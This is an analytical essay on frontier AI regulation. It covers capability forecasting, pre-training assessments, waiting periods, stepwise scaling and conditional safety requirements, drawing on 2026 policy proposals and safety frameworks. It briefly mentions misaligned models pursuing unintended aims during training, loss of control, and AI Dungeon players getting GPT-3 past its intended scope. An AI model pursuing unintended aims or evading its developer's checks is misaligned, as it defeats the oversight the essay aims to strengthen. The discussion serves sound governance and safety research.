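Anthropic's position has moved towards control of training. In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. The accompanying framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. Anthropic wanted to review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with measures of capability.

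On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that go further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set them out:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
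- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models. The government could block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would get roughly the access that employees have.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend this period.
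- Models at certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

An assessment at the start of training has to consider a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would probably need a capability forecast. Amodei's outline doesn't specify what the forecast must contain or how accurate it must be. Officials with the power to block training could act on tests of the partly trained model during a run, but before the run they would have to rely on a forecast, on the behaviour of earlier models or on the state of the company's security. A decision to block training before it starts would be easiest to defend if it were based on weak security, especially as Amodei wants a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

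The waiting period would not require a forecast, because a company would measure the finished model's capabilities. If they were significantly greater than before, researchers would have two or three months to study the model before the company used it to build a successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. It would not stop a company from starting a dangerous training run with older tools.

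The proposals face opposition from two sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider a slower pace insufficient and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would also depend on a forecast, because a developer would have to know before or during training that its model would become too powerful. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

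### What a regulator could verify

Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that a law can specify them in a way companies can't game. Capability forecasts are especially easy to game, because if a low forecast means fewer duties, a company has a reason to choose the tests, small models and fitted curve that produce one. Regulators could check some parts of the company's work much better than others.

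| Part of the forecast | What a regulator could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Chip orders, the planned length of the run and the cloud provider's records | How much computation users will spend later |
| Results from smaller models | Repeat the tests; refit the curve without the largest small model and see whether it predicts that model | Whether the company left out unfavourable runs |
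| Forecast score | When the company recorded it, and later how close it came | The effect of new training methods and tools |
| Score at which serious harm becomes possible | The evidence and reasons behind the choice | Whether the choice is right |
| List of hazards | Whether it includes those the law names | Hazards that nobody has listed |

Evaluators with access like an employee's could help with the second row by looking for runs that the company had not reported. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not fully given evaluators this access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The details of a planned model are among a company's most valuable secrets, so a regulator would also need good security.

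The law could reduce the incentive to forecast low capabilities by requiring basic safeguards regardless of the forecast. It could also penalise a company for hiding data or failing to record a prediction, but not for an honest error. Critics of SB 1047 reasonably objected to punishing engineers for failing to predict what nobody can predict reliably.

Over time, a regulator could compare the forecasts with the results. Suppose a company puts the chance of crossing a threshold at 5% for each of ten runs, and three cross it. If the estimates were right and the runs independent, three or more crossings would happen only about 1% of the time, so the regulator would have good reason to distrust the company's method. But Belfield notes that a developer does only one or two frontier runs a year, so ten runs would take five to ten years. Requiring forecasts for smaller runs too would give the regulator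 evidence sooner, but it would mostly test the method on models less capable than those the law is meant to control.

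## Can requirements written after the model exists do the same job?

Requirements written after training can still govern who uses a model, but they come too late to change its pretraining data or prevent a theft that has already happened. The developer has also just paid for a large run, which gives it a strong reason to write requirements that the model will meet. But requirements written earlier depend on forecasts that are often wrong. Some researchers would write them before the run anyway, and others would advance in steps small enough to forecast. The remaining options are to wait for the test results or not to start the run.

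### Writing requirements before the final run

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should do most of its risk management while still planning the final training run. Strong containment, which is largely information security, takes a long time to build. Starting well before release also helps the developer avoid commercial pressure to compromise on safety for a deadline.

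Under their framework, the developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It works out how known hazards could lead to that harm and chooses the test scores at which it would need stronger safeguards. It then uses scaling laws to help anticipate which of those scores the planned model will reach. After that, it only has to measure the model and look for unexpected risks during training and before release.

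The pressure is greater after the run because the developer has more to lose. Suppose a run costs $500 million and the finished model would earn $2 billion. A requirement that stops the project before the run costs the developer an expected profit of $1.5 billion, while one that blocks the release afterward costs it the full $2 billion, because the $500 million is already spent. People also tend to treat money they have already spent as a reason to continue (the sunk cost fallacy).

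SaferAI, the nonprofit where Campos works, describes another way that late safeguards can go wrong. A developer finds that a partly trained model has crossed a threshold, returns to the last saved version, changes the data and continues training until the model passes. Changes made so late may be shallow, and the process favours training methods that improve test results without making the model safer. Unlike the engineers in the tank example, who fitted their requirement to the product, this developer would be changing the model to pass the test.

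*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases written only for the decision to release a model. Such a case amounts to saying that the model is safe because testers have not found it doing anything bad. The paper points out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test aircraft don't crash. A developer that begins its safety case at release has missed the chance to reject, for example, an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

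The main objection, also raised by Ziosi and colleagues, is that a developer may not know enough to write good requirements so early. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) warns that highly specific commitments may not suit more capable future models, because researchers understand those models poorly and safeguards are changing quickly. Even Feakins and colleagues count setting safety requirements among the biggest challenges, since frontier AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive theirs.

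This objection applies more to choosing safeguards than to setting an acceptable level of risk. A developer can decide how much harm it will tolerate without knowing what its next model can do, and choose some of the safeguards later. But setting a requirement early doesn't stop a developer from weakening it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Early requirements are much more useful if somebody outside the company has to approve changes to them.

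### Waiting until tests reveal the abilities

The best evidence for waiting comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues found that a model's loss is predictable but specific abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8% and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

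Ganguli and colleagues add that developers may be unaware of most of a model's abilities even after training, because users can ask it anything. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues were mainly concerned with the consequences of deployment, but their findings also suggest that a developer can't write a requirement for an ability before discovering it.

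However, many safeguard requirements don't have to name a capability. Shevlane and colleagues suggest having security specialists attack the developer's whole infrastructure, requiring two people to authorise any change to it, and preparing to disable a model's actions quickly. A team can write and check all of these requirements before the model exists, although how strong some of the safeguards need to be still depends on a forecast.

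Uncertainty also remains after the model exists, because tests show only the least that it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in a test of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A developer that had written its requirements after the first result would have badly underestimated the model. Testing a finished model usually gives better evidence than a forecast made before training, but the developer still needs a safety margin.

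### Advancing in short steps

The addition results are less surprising if someone tests the models in order of size. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, so a developer that tested it first would have had some warning, but could not have told from that score how soon a model would reach 80%. A developer can use this approach deliberately by testing its latest model, limiting how much larger the next one is, and leaving a margin for error. Shevlane and colleagues follow the same logic when they recommend studying weaker models before a run and scaling carefully.

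Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes what the company calls approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort. The assumption doesn't cover growth over calendar time. If AI does much of the research, several capability improvements could follow within months, and the developer would probably need AI to help with safety work too. But if the assumption holds, a developer can prepare for the improvements it can foresee instead of for an arbitrarily powerful model.

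DeepMind's researchers accept some surprises. A model should not go from incapable to reliable in a single step. Surprises should be rare enough for the developer to mount an emergency response, and each should be limited to a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit the harm. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins must be, until adequate protection becomes impractical.

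Their evidence is fairly good for general capabilities. Large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people were working to improve. In one study they cite, forecasts of broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 points. On individual tasks, they found only a few jumps from chance to above 90%, such as GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately misleading test, each after compute increased about tenfold or more. But they acknowledge that no theory rules out sudden jumps.

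Smaller jumps can also be dangerous. DeepMind's researchers are somewhat reassured that most reported jumps were no larger than 50 points. But in the earlier example of a ten-stage attack, if a model's success rate on each stage rises from 50% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 60%. A developer that tested only single stages would see a jump of 45 points and might consider it tolerable.

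### How short the steps must be

SaferAI preferred OpenAI's 2023 plan to test at every doubling of effective compute over Anthropic's rule of testing at every fourfold increase. It cited evidence that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It therefore thought another important change could conceivably happen over a threefold increase or less.

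The table shows how many tests would fall within such a change, assuming that it could begin at any point between two tests.

| Increase in compute over which the ability emerges | Tests with twofold steps | Tests with fourfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 times | 1 or 2 | 1, or none about 21% of the time |
| 1.5 times | 1, or none about 42% of the time | 1, or none about 71% of the time |

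Twofold steps are clearly better, but they don't guarantee a warning. A test also helps only if the ability has developed far enough to affect the score. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that nobody knows how often a developer would have to test. They argue that OpenAI's schedule assumes a 1.5-fold increase can never unlock a dangerous ability. They wrote the paper for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the views are their own.

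Shorter steps require more rounds of tests, which take staff and time. They also don't address improvements that need no extra training, such as the scaffold that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with one buffer for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and another for further training with about 10% of the pretraining compute. Once developments exceed these buffers, the developer must write a new case. A large reinforcement learning run could use up the second buffer by itself.

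### When the warning does not come first

Even with short steps, a dangerous ability may appear before the weaker "precursor" that testers are watching for, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns. A model may also reach the same result in several ways. Collman and colleagues argue that practical knowledge of biology, the ability to learn arbitrary skills, or very good planning and delegation could each be enough for someone to engineer a pathogen with the model's help. A developer that watched only for biological knowledge could miss the other two.

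How much a missing precursor matters depends on the hazard. If harm would require someone to misuse the model, the developer can still test it after the run and keep it from the public, provided nobody steals it. If the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer didn't intend, harm could occur during training or internal use, before the final tests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some harms could be irreversible, which leaves little opportunity to learn from mistakes. Short steps therefore address misuse better than loss of control.

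### Not starting the run

A developer that can't foresee what a model will be able to do could decide not to train it. Collman and colleagues come close to this position. They want developers to estimate the total risk of their work, including risks from causes nobody has thought of, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They say a developer that continues should explain publicly why it thinks the risk is worthwhile. They expect an honest estimate to show that continued scaling is reckless, and they think disaster is the most likely result of building artificial superintelligence.

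Their main criticism is that companies list individual risks and treat all others as negligible. They argue that even a rough estimate of the remaining risk would be useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or 0.2% chance. Over ten independent runs with the same risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 89%, 18% or 2%, respectively.

Of the four approaches, this one deals most directly with unlisted hazards. But a developer has little evidence for estimating them, and two careful teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. One team could stop while the other continued, and no test would settle the disagreement soon. If a single company stops, its competitors can still train similar models.

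DeepMind's researchers reply in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that never building such systems would avoid the harm but also give up enormous benefits in medicine, education and science. Safety engineers face a similar trade-off, and in Britain they reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows them to stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues bring up this principle because even a tiny chance of human extinction would otherwise seem to rule out any system. But developers would still need some idea of the risk to judge whether another precaution was worth its cost.

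### Flight tests and reactor start-up

Engineers in other fields also operate systems before they know everything about them. Before a new aircraft's first flight, its engineers use calculations, wind tunnels and ground vibration tests to predict the speed at which flutter will begin. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing. Pilots start well below the predicted speed, and at each test speed the team measures how quickly small vibrations die away. If they die away more slowly than predicted, the team stops and revises its calculations. If the measurements match the predictions, the team permits a slightly higher speed, which widens the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which pilots may fly.

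Nuclear engineers approach a reactor's first chain reaction in a similar way. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and sustains itself when *k* is 1. Below that point, with a steady source of neutrons, the neutron count is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (1 − *k*).

This expression equals 10 when *k* is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. As operators withdraw the control rods in steps, the inverse of the count falls toward zero, so they can estimate the rod position at which the reaction will become self-sustaining before they reach it. If the estimate disagrees with their earlier calculation, they stop. Once the reaction sustains itself, they test the reactor at low power and then raise the power in stages.

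Both practices depend on validated physics. Engineers know which measurement to watch and have good reason to expect it to change noticeably before the danger arrives. AI developers don't know of any quantity that must approach zero before a model learns to break into networks. Even pretraining loss doesn't show how far a model is from gaining a particular ability.

Pilots can also usually slow down, and reactor operators can usually reinsert the control rods, to return to conditions that engineers have already tested. Even so, severe flutter can destroy a wing within seconds, and a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown. An AI developer can restore an earlier version of a model, but this doesn't undo a theft or an attack on outside systems.

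Starting small isn't enough without this understanding. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test at low power, a condition in which its design was unstable. A small trial of a frontier model may also mislead its developer if the dangerous behaviour appears only in larger runs or with better tools.

These practices support the case for writing requirements early, because engineers set limits and stopping rules before each step. They also show that engineers needn't foresee everything before they begin, as long as they understand the next step well enough and can limit the damage if they are wrong. AI developers could copy at least part of this procedure by writing down the range of scores they expect before each increase in compute, and stopping if the result falls outside it. This would show when the forecasting method had failed, though it would not prove that a model inside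 the range was safe.

### Conditional requirements

A developer can write a requirement before training without claiming to know what the model will do, in the form "if the model can do X, then safeguard Y must already be in place." Campos and colleagues give a fictional example based on the hacking test Cybench. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that can't do this must pause development. They concede that such numerical links between capability and risk are still difficult to establish.

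This rule fixes the test, the threshold, the safeguard and the consequence of not having the safeguard. The developer doesn't have to predict whether the model will score 60%, and if it chooses a more convenient threshold after seeing the score, it visibly changes its own rule. As with a chip designed for an unknown car, someone must later check whether the condition holds. The wording also matters. Collman and colleagues criticise DeepMind's 2025 framework because its response to a dangerous result "may" include a pause, which leaves the company free to continue.

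The word "already" brings back part of the forecasting problem, because the safeguard has to be ready in time. Suppose that a security upgrade takes nine months, the threshold is 60, and the scores of a developer's best models are rising by 3 points a month. The developer must start work when the score reaches

60 − (9 × 3) = 33,

even though its current model is well below the threshold. If scores then rise by 5 points a month, a model reaches 60 after 5.4 months, and the upgrade is 3.6 months late. The developer could avoid this by not training a stronger model until the upgrade is finished. It would then need a less accurate forecast but might have to wait.

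A developer can't use the finished model's score to decide whether to filter the pretraining data, because the filtering happens before training. The developer has to either filter the data for every large run or base the decision on a forecast and accept the forecast's errors.

Somebody must also have thought of X. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to look for new hazards without restricting themselves to a list. Their example is a model that can process very long prompts, and so could help with biological weapons using knowledge supplied by a user instead of learned in training. A developer could commit in advance to stop training if testers find any unlisted ability that could cause severe harm, and to resume only after writing requirements for that ability and meeting them. But the testers would still have to notice the ability, and a safeguard designed for it is unlikely to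 be ready.
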